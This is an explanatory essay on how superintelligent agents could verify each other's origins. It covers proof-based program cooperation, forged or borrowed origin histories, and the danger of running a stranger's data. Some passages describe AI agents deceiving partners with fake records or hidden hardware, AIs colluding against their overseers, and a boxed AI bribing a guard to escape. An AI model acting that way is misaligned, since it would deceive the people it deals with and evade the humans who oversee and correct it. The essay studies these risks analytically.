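# Trust between advanced AI agents through verifying each other's origins

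## Why AI agents may be unable to trust each other's code

Origin verification is a proposed way for two advanced AI agents to decide whether to trust each other. Each agent examines who built the other, in what kind of world, and by what process. The proposal mainly concerns superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Two of them might meet as strangers, with much to gain from working together but no court to enforce a deal. The literature directly about the idea is small, mostly forum posts and talks. Game theorists and computer scientists have done much more work on code inspection, where an agent decides whether to trust another by reading its program, running it, or proving things about it. If code inspection worked reliably, an agent's origin would hardly matter.

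### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the problem is a game in which two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. They play only once. The payoffs below come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
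| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defection is better for A whatever B does (in game theory terms, it dominates cooperation), and the same is true for B. Two players who reason this way get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

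If A's choice has no bearing on B's, A does better by defecting, however likely it thinks B is to cooperate. If that probability is p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has one of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is always 2 points higher. Cooperating can be better only if the two choices depend on each other. For example, if B will do whatever A does, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation therefore depends largely on conditional cooperators, agents that cooperate only if they expect the other side to cooperate, and on what could justify that expectation.

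Human players often bring sympathy or a sense of fairness to the game, which changes the real payoffs. In his essay, Yudkowsky removes both with an invented case. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can produce only by working with a paperclip maximizer, an AI that values nothing except paperclips and can make them from the same substance. If both sides cooperate, they save two billion lives and make two paperclips. If both defect, they save one billion and make one. If the humans defect while the AI cooperates, three billion people are saved. Few people would feel guilty about cheating such a partner, and the AI would feel nothing about cheating them, but both sides do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two AI agents from unrelated civilizations could easily be in this position.

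### Programs that read each other before acting

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the game in which the players submit computer programs. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same, a definition restated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

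The simplest cooperative example is a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces it to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, who described it before Tennenholtz did. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who uses any other program makes the opponent defect and gets at most 2, so neither player has a reason to switch.

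CliqueBot's matching is fragile because two programs that behave identically but encode their text differently will defect against each other. A list of approved programs would allow more of them to cooperate, but someone has to draw it up in advance, and strangers have no such list. Looser text matching can still be useful. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament in which many entrants had their programs look for a particular string that signaled cooperation. He doubted that the trick made sense on reflection, but thought such hacks could be better than nothing for a program with little computing power to analyze its opponent.

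A program might instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs do this naively, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoided this regress with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

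Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s. The theorem says that if a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that its opponent cooperates and would cooperate too, making the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates.

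Barasz and colleagues claim that cooperation between agents of this kind is "robust" and that the agents are "unexploitable". Cooperation is robust because the two programs don't need the same source code; two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use somewhat different proof systems. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and FairBot meets this condition as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Robustness here covers only differences in how honest programs are written, and does not protect against a forged program.

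FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates blindly with everyone, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. PrudentBot refines FairBot by also requiring proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and exploits blind cooperators. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks the payoffs represent. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting blind cooperators by pointing out that people feel no duty to repay a cold virus for staying mild. They also show that no program does best against every opponent, because another program can always single it out for punishment.

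Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which searches only for proofs up to a fixed maximum length. Two DupocBots still cooperate if that length is large enough. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved this in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues put the result into a framework that a computer can check line by line. Researchers have also brought language models into such games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

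So cooperation between strangers in a one-shot game is possible in principle, even between programs as different as a human-made AI and an extraterrestrial one made of crystal, the pairing imagined in the forum post *AI cooperation in practice*. But it depends on how well the programs can see each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents and varied the amount. More transparency raised the level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, and also the level that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. With no transparency at all, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. (For Duclaux and colleagues this is a reason for caution, since AI agents that cooperate with each other may be colluding against the people who oversee them.)

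### Where code inspection may fail

All these results assume that the program an agent reads is the program that will act. Barasz and colleagues say the most artificial part of their setup is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Outside a tournament, an agent can send a file and claim to be running it, but this is weak evidence of what code its machine is running. The recipient can run the file in isolation and compare its outputs with the other agent's behavior. A dishonest agent can defeat this check by running the honest program internally and passing on its answers until it benefits from betrayal.

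Access to the other agent's logs would help more, but logs can at best show that a given program ran, not that nothing else ran beside it. Contributors to forum discussions have suggested keeping the machine too busy to run anything else. If an inspector knows the agent's total computing power and how much the declared program needs, it can demand that the agent use the rest on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. In a related scheme, the inspector sends code that takes ten seconds on the declared chip and at least twenty on the fastest known imitation, so an answer after ten and a half seconds suggests that the declared chip ran it. Both schemes fail if the other agent has a faster algorithm than the inspector knows of, better hardware, or more hardware elsewhere. Superintelligences seem especially likely to have such hidden advantages.

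Inspecting the hardware itself is more reliable, and people working on verification between rival states have studied it in some detail. Rivals are unlikely to agree on a chip that both trust. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes the researcher Cankaya's design, which doesn't need one. Data enters and leaves a building by fiber-optic cable, and an optical splitter, which contains no electronics and cannot alter the signal, sends a copy to each side's own computers. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, outlines a system meant to fit onto existing AI hardware, keep confidential data inside the monitored facility and disclose only what the parties had agreed on beforehand. Such designs suit a known building that both sides can visit, but they do little if an agent might have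 a second building that the other side doesn't know about.

Even an agent that has another agent's true source code still has to understand it. Joey Marcellino objected in a post on the forum LessWrong that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, a vast array of learned numbers, and that nobody has shown that proving things about such an object is computationally feasible. A commenter guessed that sufficiently advanced superintelligences may no longer be neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a way to move beyond them by using neural networks to learn, then extracting their knowledge and algorithms into conventional software that comes with a formal proof. Agents could also settle for less than proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to infer approximately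 what an opponent's code does. An agent that relies on such an inference loses the guarantee that made FairBot unexploitable, because an opponent can write code to mislead the language model.

Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing such as defect. Many individual programs can still be proved to behave in a certain way, and agents that want to be trusted can choose to be among them. A FairBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so with an unreadable opponent it loses a chance to cooperate but isn't exploited. Proof length is the more practical worry, and Barasz and colleagues concede that even the bounded versions of their agents might need intractably long computations.

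An agent may also have reasons to keep its code private. The code could reveal weaknesses that an attacker can use, or the worst deal the agent would accept. If an agent can prove its code to another without the other's consent, it might first rewrite itself to refuse everything except a split that heavily favors it, then present the proof so that the other must accept that split or get nothing. Cryptography offers partial remedies. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Secure multi-party computation, which *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* discusses as a replacement for a trusted intermediary, lets parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret from each other. *Proof of Collusion* combines such tools with proof-based cooperation and the formal verification of neural networks, and warns that the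 wide cooperation they might permit between AIs could be very bad. Agents may also not need to disclose their code in full. In the games in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), each program receives only a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. All these methods can establish facts about a program, but whether that program controls the agent's resources still depends on the hardware.

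The same gap affects a suggestion from the forum discussions that each agent write a separate negotiator program instead of showing its own code. The two negotiators would meet in a closed environment that reveals only their verdict. Agents could then keep their own code secret, and it wouldn't matter if that code included unreadable neural networks. Each agent would also have an incentive to submit a negotiator simple enough for the other side to analyze. But an agent could submit a sincere negotiator and then ignore the verdict. The suggestion's defender accepted that it works only if both sides already know that the verdict will bind them.

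### Building a new agent together

If existing agents are hard to verify, two agents could build a new one and watch each other do it. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an AI mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) proposed that two AIs agree on a weighted average of their utility functions (the scores by which each ranks outcomes), build a third AI to maximize it, and give that AI all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new AI only during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. Minds that cannot merge might instead reprogram themselves to share a utility function, but someone would have to verify the change. A trusted third party might do this, though Dai noted that the last two groups of such minds would have no third party left.

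The handover looks like a new prisoner's dilemma, since an agent that gives up its resources first could lose them. Dai and others worked out a solution in later discussion. Agents A and B program the new AI to act exactly as A would have if only A transfers its resources, and exactly as B would have if only B does, so neither agent loses anything by transferring first.

Agreeing on the design is hard. Suppose the two agents must divide a dollar and each values every cent equally. An AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities gives the whole dollar to the agent with the greater weight, and with equal weights it is indifferent between all divisions, so no choice of weights makes it insist on an even split. One proposed fix is to draw the weights by lottery. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) argues that two agents who are rational by the standards of decision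 theory may be willing to merge only into an agent that is not.

Critics in the forum discussions raise a simpler objection, that joint construction moves the original problem elsewhere. An agent could help build the shared successor as agreed while secretly building a second, hostile one, or it could fail to shut down after the transfer. Both sides can trust the new AI because they saw it made, but watching its construction doesn't show them what the other side held back. Joint construction also needs a place that both agents can observe closely, which agents separated by interstellar distances may not have.

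Watching the construction still gives each side evidence that a transmitted program does not. A commenter on the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that an agent that creates another knows its creation's goals for certain, whereas an agent that meets another cannot learn its goals just by receiving its source code. "For certain" is too strong for today's AI systems, whose developers often find out only after training what they have made. Even so, a maker has evidence that a stranger lacks. Two finished agents meeting for the first time did not see each other being made, so they would have to recover that evidence some other way, perhaps by simulating the people who built them. Could knowing where the other came from give each agent enough reason to cooperate, even if neither can trust the code it receives?

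## The proposal to simulate the other agent's creators

The proposal to simulate the other agent's creators comes from a comment on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on April 7, 2009. Another commenter objected, and the proposer replied in a few sentences. The proposal is short and leaves out several steps, which anyone who wants to use the procedure has to fill in. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* index page lists 16 comments on Dai's post, compared with 147 on the forum post about Barasz and colleagues' proof-based programs.

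Dai wrote about related questions before and after this post. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a mailing-list message called "prove your source code" from July 14, 2008, two days before *trade or merge?*, and a LessWrong post called "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation" from July 31, 2009.

### From predicting an agent to predicting its creators

In Newcomb's problem, a being that is very good at predicting people offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being fills the boxes before the player chooses, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Yet players who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000.

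Philosophers had noticed by 1969 that Newcomb's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting corresponds to taking both boxes, and cooperating to taking only the closed one. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is assumed to be reliable, but when two agents meet as strangers, each needs some reason to think that the other has predicted it correctly.

One agent could simulate the other directly. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes two players who cannot communicate but who each have perfect copies of both their brains. Each can run the same negotiation in private, confident that the other will reach the same conclusion, so neither needs to trust the other. The essay calls this acausal trade, because no information passes between the players, and extends the idea to trades between superintelligences.

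Such a trade requires an accurate copy of the mind that will make the decision, and a stranger's code may not provide one. The LessWrong proposal instead requires simulating the other agent's creators. If they were anything like humans, their minds were far simpler than the agent's, and a superintelligence could hope to understand them well. They also lived before the two agents met, so a simulation of their lives doesn't have to include the other agent simulating its partner. This avoids the endless regress that arises when two programs run each other.

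The proposal makes sense only if agents can have reason to cooperate without reading each other's code. In a related discussion in the same forum circle, Dai and a defender of timeless decision theory disagreed about whether they can. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were settling the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other agents that reason the same way. It cooperates if doing so makes the other side's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. The defender thought Dai was wrong to assume that agents could establish such a link only by examining source code in detail. If the defender was right, knowing how the other agent came to exist might help to establish one.

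### The four steps

Suppose humans built agent A and a civilization in another galaxy built agent B. The agents first exchange origin data, meaning records of their creators, their worlds and how they were built. B needs enough information to start a simulation of human society some decades before A existed, and A needs equivalent information about B's creators.

B then runs its simulation of the humans and observes how they reason about cooperation. The proposer assumed that the simulated people would not know that anyone was watching: "They're just discussing one-shot PD [prisoner's dilemma] on some blog." This was a joke about the commenters, who were doing exactly that and so could have been the simulated creators. The simulated people's ignorance matters because people who know that a powerful stranger is judging them have a reason to appear trustworthy.

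B would want to know whether these people would cooperate with a partner they expected to cooperate, even one they had no sympathy for. Yudkowsky's case of the paperclip maximizer would be a useful test, since kindness toward the partner plays no part in it. In another LessWrong discussion, two people each design an AI, the AIs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with their code hidden, and each designer receives their own AI's total score. The creators' attitude might matter because a designer who thinks it rational to defect in such a game has a reason to build an AI that defects.

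Publishing the idea makes it harder to assume that the simulated people don't know about it. Anyone who has read the thread knows that a distant agent might one day examine what people wrote there, and could praise cooperation just to impress that agent. B could compare what the simulated people write with how they treat strangers when they have nothing to gain. The proposer was relying on a superintelligence being very good at understanding people, which presumably includes noticing when they are pretending.

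Next, B checks whether A carries its creators' values. The standard in the thread is whether A is a successful extrapolation of those values, meaning roughly that it acts on what its creators would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An agent that meets this standard is a faithful successor, while one that has only learned to repeat its creators' stated principles may not be. To test this, the proposer suggested running "a few simulations" of A's birth, starting a few decades earlier. Each would run until the simulated humans had built an AI, which B would then examine.

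The proposer gave no reason for simulating A's birth more than once, but a single run could go well by luck. If nine runs out of ten produced a faithful successor, B could conclude that the humans' methods were fairly dependable. The actual A might still be the one in ten that wasn't faithful. A may also have rewritten itself many times since its birth, and a simulation that stops at the birth wouldn't show those changes.

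Finally, each agent decides whether to cooperate. If B finds that the humans who built A would have cooperated with a partner they expected to cooperate, and that A probably resembles them, B can expect A to be a conditional cooperator. A reaches a similar conclusion about B by studying B's makers. Each then cooperates if it also expects the other to have reached a favorable conclusion, and defects if the evidence is too weak. B can cooperate without sharing or even liking human values, as long as it has reason to think that agents with those values, built by those people, cooperate with partners that do the same.

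### "Two problems instead of one"

The second commenter objected that the proposal replaces one problem with two. Instead of asking whether the other agent can be trusted, an agent has to ask whether the creators' claims about their values are valid and whether the other agent is a successful extrapolation of those values. The commenter thought this less efficient unless at least one of the answers was already known.

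The objection has some force because both answers have to be favorable. If B is 90 percent sure of each, and its errors are independent, it is only 81 percent sure of both. The exception in the objection also matters, because two AIs built by rival companies on Earth would already know a great deal about what humans value and could concentrate on whether each company's AI had inherited those values. Agents from different galaxies would not start with that kind of knowledge about each other's creators.

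The proposer replied that B doesn't need to believe a constitution, a company's mission statement or anything else A's human creators wrote about themselves, because it can watch the simulated creators make choices and infer their values. B could also find out whether A inherited those values by simulating A's creation. The proposer thought this would still take fewer resources and be less messy than arranging a mutual reprogramming with a galaxy-sized brain.

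This deals with the creators' honesty, but B still has to find out what the creators valued and whether A inherited those values. B can investigate both with the same kind of simulation, without first having to trust the code A sends.

Simulation doesn't entirely free B from inspecting code. Each run ends with a newly built AI, and B must read its program, prove things about it or test its behavior to judge whether it is a faithful successor. If the program is a vast neural network, Marcellino's objection about proofs still applies. But B is in a better position than before. It controls the machine that runs the simulated AI, so the AI can't have hidden hardware elsewhere. B can restart the AI, place it in thousands of situations and see what it does when it would gain from betrayal. The new AI is probably also much simpler than the mature A. These advantages seem to me the best case for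 the proposal, provided that the simulated AI is close enough to the real one.

The proposer thought this would largely reduce the problem to two others. The agents must verify that the data they gave each other about their origins is accurate, since A could send the history of a kinder civilization than the one that built it. They must also verify that each treats the other's simulated creators ethically. The proposer warned against a "victory candescence", which apparently means destroying the simulated people once the simulator has its answer.

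An outsider may be able to check whether the data is accurate, because it concerns past events that could have left traces. Ethical treatment is harder to verify because it happens inside the other agent's own computers. If A cannot see what program B is running, it also cannot see how B treats the humans it simulates. A faithful successor to humanity would presumably care about how they are treated, so the checking procedure could itself give the two agents a reason to fight.

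### What the proposal takes for granted

A superintelligence may not have enough computing power to do what the reply in the thread assumes it can. B would have to simulate decades of a society's history several times, in enough detail that its members reason as the originals did. It would also have to simulate the construction of an AI, which may itself need an enormous amount of computation. Simulating only the people who mattered most would reduce the work, but B would first need to know who they were.

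Getting enough data may be even harder. A might have its creators' messages, research papers and training records, but probably not detailed records of their brains, and many of the creators may have died before anyone thought to make such records. B could fill the gaps by inventing people who fit the surviving records, but those people might differ from the creators in a way that matters, such as whether they would betray a stranger if the stakes were high enough.

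History also has to be predictable enough for the reruns to be informative. Suppose one laboratory actually finished first because a rival lost its funding. In some of B's runs the rival might keep its funding and build a different AI, and in others nobody might build an AI. B could try to force each run to follow the known events, but this requires more data and makes the result depend more on A's account of them. Without this correction, B may learn only how AIs built by this kind of civilization tend to turn out, which is weaker evidence about A.

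The procedure also requires both agents to carry it out. Suppose that B studies A's human creators, concludes that A is a conditional cooperator and decides to cooperate, but A never studies B's creators. A has no reason to expect cooperation, so it defects and gets 5 while B gets 0. B therefore needs to predict what A will conclude about B, as well as what A's creators were like. B can't observe A's simulation and has little reason to trust A's claim that it ran one. B might get some indirect evidence from its own simulation of A's creators. If they discussed this procedure before they built A, A probably knows about it, although B would still have to guess whether A thought it was worth doing.

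## Checking the account an agent gives of its origin

Even if both agents carry out the procedure, each must start with a record from the agent it is judging. Suppose again that humans built A, a distant civilization built B, and B is examining A's record. B's simulation of humanity can only be as accurate as that record.

### What the record has to contain

To simulate A's creation, B needs to know how human bodies and brains work. It also needs a snapshot of the world at the chosen starting date, including who worked in AI research, what they believed, how much money and computing power they had, and who was competing with them. Finally, B needs a record of how the developers built A: its design, its training data, the tests it passed and failed, and why they kept one version and dropped another.

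B also needs a history of the changes A has made to itself since it was created, to connect the AI in the laboratory to the agent now asking for trust. If any change is missing from that history, a different agent could have taken over at that point.

Some of this information takes up very little space. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, McConnell (2021) estimates that a program simulating the orbits of the 1,000 most significant objects in a solar system would fit into less than 100 kilobytes, including each object's starting position and speed. Describing a person takes far more. One human genome takes up roughly 750 megabytes before compression, and it leaves out everything the person has learned.

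### False, selective and borrowed histories

A dishonest agent does best if it persuades the other agent to cooperate and then defects. An agent that killed its creators has an especially strong reason to lie. The forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that civilizations treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well. If many civilizations did this, the agents with the worst histories would gain the most from lying about them.

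A gap in A's record doesn't show that A plans to defect. Honest agents also have reasons to edit their records, because a civilization's full history includes its weapon designs and the weaknesses of its AI. Sharing that history could also cause unintended harm. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes aliens who send information about their biology to protect humans from alien diseases. Humans then use the information to create a disease. A might also be wrong about its own past if its creators lied to it or lost their files.

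A record can mislead B in three ways. In a forged history, some of the events never happened. A selective history contains only real events but omits important ones, such as the week the developers switched off a safety test to meet a deadline. A borrowed history is true and may be complete, but it belongs to a different agent. Suppose two laboratories on Earth each built a superintelligence, and the one built by careless developers destroyed the other. The survivor could send B the history of the AI it destroyed, and every event B checked would be real.

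### Looking for contradictions

B can start by checking whether the record is internally consistent. It can use the motions of the Earth and Moon to calculate when and where people should have seen solar eclipses, then look for reports of them in diaries and newspapers. It can also check whether factories produced enough chips to do the computing that A's training supposedly needed.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* imagines how much careful readers could learn from very little data. The stars flicker in a pattern that gives humanity 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and physicists and cryptographers spend years developing theories about the universe it came from. A superintelligence with a whole civilization's archives would have far more data.

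This check works best against a forger who invents documents one at a time, because each new document has to agree with all the earlier ones. But a superintelligence could simulate an imaginary civilization and copy out what its inhabitants wrote, and those documents would fit together because they came from a single simulated world. Simulated people would also misremember dates and lie in their diaries, as real people do, so B couldn't detect the forgery by its lack of mistakes. Selective and borrowed histories pass this check even more easily, because real events don't contradict each other.

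### Commitments and relics

B would learn more from evidence that A could not have tailored to B. For example, A or its creators could have settled the contents of the record before they knew who would ask for it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible if the function is secure. If B received the fingerprint long ago, it can compute the fingerprint of the record A sends now and check whether the two match. Cryptographic records of AI training can use the same method.

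A match shows that the record is old, but not that it is true. A forger could prepare a pleasant history centuries in advance, since it can guess that most partners will want to hear about honest creators who kept their promises. It could also commit to a thousand different histories and reveal only the one that suits the partner it meets, so B needs to know how many commitments A made. And a superintelligence might find a weakness in a hash function that the people who designed the function thought secure.

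Creators can also commit themselves publicly by broadcasting into space before their AI exists. *Warning Aliens* urges humanity to do this now, advising aliens not to execute, compile or build anything based on messages from Earth until they have somehow verified that a malicious AI isn't in control there. A later AI couldn't recall the signal, and anyone who had received it would notice if the AI left the warning out of its record. The post concedes that the warning would also make aliens more suspicious of an AI that turned out well.

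Commenters on the post doubted that anyone would hear the message. One asked whether a civilization with today's human technology at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, could receive it, and how much the equipment would cost each side. Creators with weak transmitters or an unusually noisy star might have sent nothing that B could detect, so B shouldn't conclude much from hearing nothing.

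Physical relics might include ruins, layers of industrial soot in ice, or old spacecraft, some of which B could date by measuring radioactive decay. Relics on Earth are poor evidence if A controls the planet, because it can remove real ones and make fakes. A relic that left Earth before A existed is harder to tamper with. In 1977 NASA launched two Voyager probes, each carrying a golden record of pictures and sounds from Earth. If B found one, it would have a sample of human culture that predates any superintelligence. But A might have caught up with the probe and replaced it. The sample is also selective, because the people who compiled the record left out images of war.

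### Seeing the past by its light

An observer 1,000 light-years from Earth sees it as it was 1,000 years ago. A cannot change the light and radio waves that left Earth before A existed. The futurist Adam Ford argues that advanced agents will find it hard to hide their histories. This kind of observation is probably the best support for that claim, but it works only if the important events gave off a signal, someone was in the right place to receive it, and the receiver was sensitive enough to detect it.

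The observer's position matters because nobody can overtake light. If A's creators finished it 500 years ago, the light from that year is now 500 light-years from Earth. B can see the event only if it has a telescope at that distance now, will have one farther out when the light arrives, or recorded the light as it passed. A report from a distant outpost would also take centuries to reach a meeting near Earth.

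If A travels to meet B, B has some time to observe A's home before A arrives. *Warning Aliens* considers a trip from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. A ship traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after a radio signal sent when it left. At 99 percent, the gap shrinks to about 25,000 years. During that time B could watch what happened on Earth after the ship left, but light from the decades before A's birth would have passed B earlier, when B had no particular reason to watch Earth.

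Distance also limits how much detail B can see. B would need telescopes spread across nearly 600 million kilometers, about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to distinguish objects one meter apart from 100 light-years away in visible light. Their mirrors would need a total area roughly ten times the Earth's surface to collect even one photon per second from a sunlit square meter of ground. A superintelligence might build this, but it would have to do so before knowing which planet would matter.

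Radio waves could carry more information about what people said. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) notes that a sufficiently sensitive telescope can detect the Earth's unintended radio leakage across interstellar distances. The signal is 100 times weaker at ten times the distance, and eventually it becomes too weak to distinguish from natural radio noise. B might be able to tell that humans were broadcasting even at distances far too great for it to make out any of the programs.

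Many of the events that decide whether an AI is a faithful successor cannot be observed from a distance, because developers talk in closed rooms, code runs inside buildings, and encrypted messages travel through optical fiber. Light that left Earth long ago is better evidence of large public events, such as wars and the growth of cities. It could also show whether humans were still thriving a century after A took control. If A describes a happy partnership with its creators, but B has images of the Earth being taken apart for raw materials, B can reject A's account without further checks.

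Creators who expect to be watched could alter the light that observers receive from them. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, mention a proposal to hide the Earth by using lasers to replace the sunlight it blocks when it passes in front of the Sun. This would hide one regular dip in brightness from observers in the lasers' path. Faking the light of a whole civilization in every direction for decades would be much harder.

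B's observations make a stronger test if B keeps them secret until A has handed over its record, because a forger then has to guess what B has seen. If B knows 20 independent facts about Earth's past, and a forger has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 12 percent chance of getting them all right. The test mainly catches forgers who invent a civilization, since an A that kept good records of its planet can pass even with a selective or borrowed history.

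### Re-enacting the record

None of these checks shows that the record describes the origin of the agent that sent it. To test this, B can start a birth simulation from the record and see whether the simulated people build an AI like the A it has met. Because of chance events, even a true record won't produce A every time.

Suppose an honest record yields an agent that matches A in 30 percent of runs, while a crude forgery does so in 3 percent. B starts with even odds that the record is honest, runs the simulation once and gets a match. Because a match is ten times as likely with an honest record (0.30 divided by 0.03), the odds become 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 percent. If B instead does ten independent runs and three of them match, the odds rise to about 100 to 1.

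Those numbers depend on how B defines a match. If B requires the simulated AI to be identical to A, even an honest record will almost never pass, and if B accepts any AI that can speak politely, nearly every record will. B also sees only what A chooses to show. Re-enacting another agent's true history should produce that agent, so B can detect a borrowed history only if A visibly behaves differently from the result. A careless laboratory's AI could still pass by presenting a gentler rival's history and imitating that rival's behavior.

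A more capable forger can run the test itself. It writes many false records, simulates each one, and keeps one that yields a matching agent in 30 percent of runs, as an honest record would. B's result is then equally likely whether the record is honest or forged, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Further runs don't help, because both records produce matches at the same rate.

B may not know whether it faces a crude forger or one that searches. If B thinks that half of dishonest agents would search successfully, the re-enactment can never raise odds of 1 to 1 above 2 to 1, however many times B runs it. If only a tenth would, the limit is 10 to 1. Searching may be quite feasible for a superintelligence that can run birth simulations at all, although it has to simulate many candidate histories where B simulates one. B can make the search harder by combining the re-enactment with its secret observations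 and with old commitments. A forger would then need a record that produces the right agent, fits light the forger hasn't seen, and matches a fingerprint it can no longer change.

### Running data from a stranger

A re-enactment requires B to run data from an agent it doesn't yet trust. People involved in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have debated a similar danger for years. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports on the physicist Robert Carrigan, who suggested that a "SETI hacker" might hide something harmful in a radio message. He proposed analyzing such messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned reply that no isolation is certain to work.

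They accept that people could print a simple picture or a short text and study it on paper. But a sender with a lot to say would probably compress it, and the instructions for decompressing it are a program with far too many steps to carry out by hand. McConnell explains how a sender could teach strangers to run such programs. The sender would start with sums in which one symbol is unknown, so that readers learn the symbol for addition, and build up to a small programming language. The readers could then run programs whose purpose they didn't understand.

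Hippke and Learned then imagine that the message contains an AI. Cautious humans run it on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power, or makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out. This holds only if the chance doesn't keep shrinking and the humans never stop the experiment. With a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 per day, the AI has about a 1 percent chance of escaping in ten days and 63 percent in 1,000 days. B could therefore limit the danger by keeping its runs short.

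The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by the paper, and in *Malware from Space* (2018) he wrote only that humans were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. One commenter on that post argued that aliens couldn't write malware for an operating system they had never seen. Another answered that all general-purpose computers can run the same programs in principle, so the sender doesn't need to know the receiver's hardware. This answer matters more for origin verification, because B would deliberately build whatever machinery the record needs. The second commenter added that a program on an isolated computer can do no harm until information leaves that computer.

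Screening the data first would help only if B could recognize an attack. A commenter on the LessWrong post *could a single alien message destroy us* thought that very few messages from advanced aliens would be both deadly and detectable by a panel of human experts. Unlike those experts, B might be as capable as its attacker, but it would still have to protect against every weakness, while A would need to find only one.

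Views differ on how often B should expect an attack. Turchin argues in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* that dangerous messages could outnumber harmless ones, because a message containing an AI that takes over its recipients and makes them retransmit it would spread from one civilization to the next, while an ordinary greeting would not. Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

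They advise human senders to transmit plain text and simple images, and no code. A could likewise send only descriptions and let B write the simulator. This would remove many ways to attack B's computers, but a simulation's starting conditions also determine what it computes. A could describe a world in which the simulated people build a hostile AI designed to manipulate whoever is watching. B could protect itself by limiting the output of each run to one bit, indicating match or no match. A hostile AI might still produce a false match, but it could do little to persuade B of anything else. B would also lose most of what it hoped to learn by watching the creators.

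*Warning Aliens* proposes a warning that would make this especially awkward for an honest A. Aliens who followed it would refuse to run anything from Earth until they had verified who was in control there, and a birth simulation would be one way to verify that. B could start with old light, relics and plain text, which it can examine without running A's programs, and attempt a re-enactment only if that evidence is good.

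## Verifying how present-day AI systems were made

B has to reconstruct A's past from whatever evidence survives. Checking the origin of an AI system built on Earth today is easier, because the developer can keep records during the work and other people can repeat parts of it on their own computers. The methods for doing this grew out of the older problem of checking whether an ordinary program really came from its published source code.

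### Thompson's compiler attack

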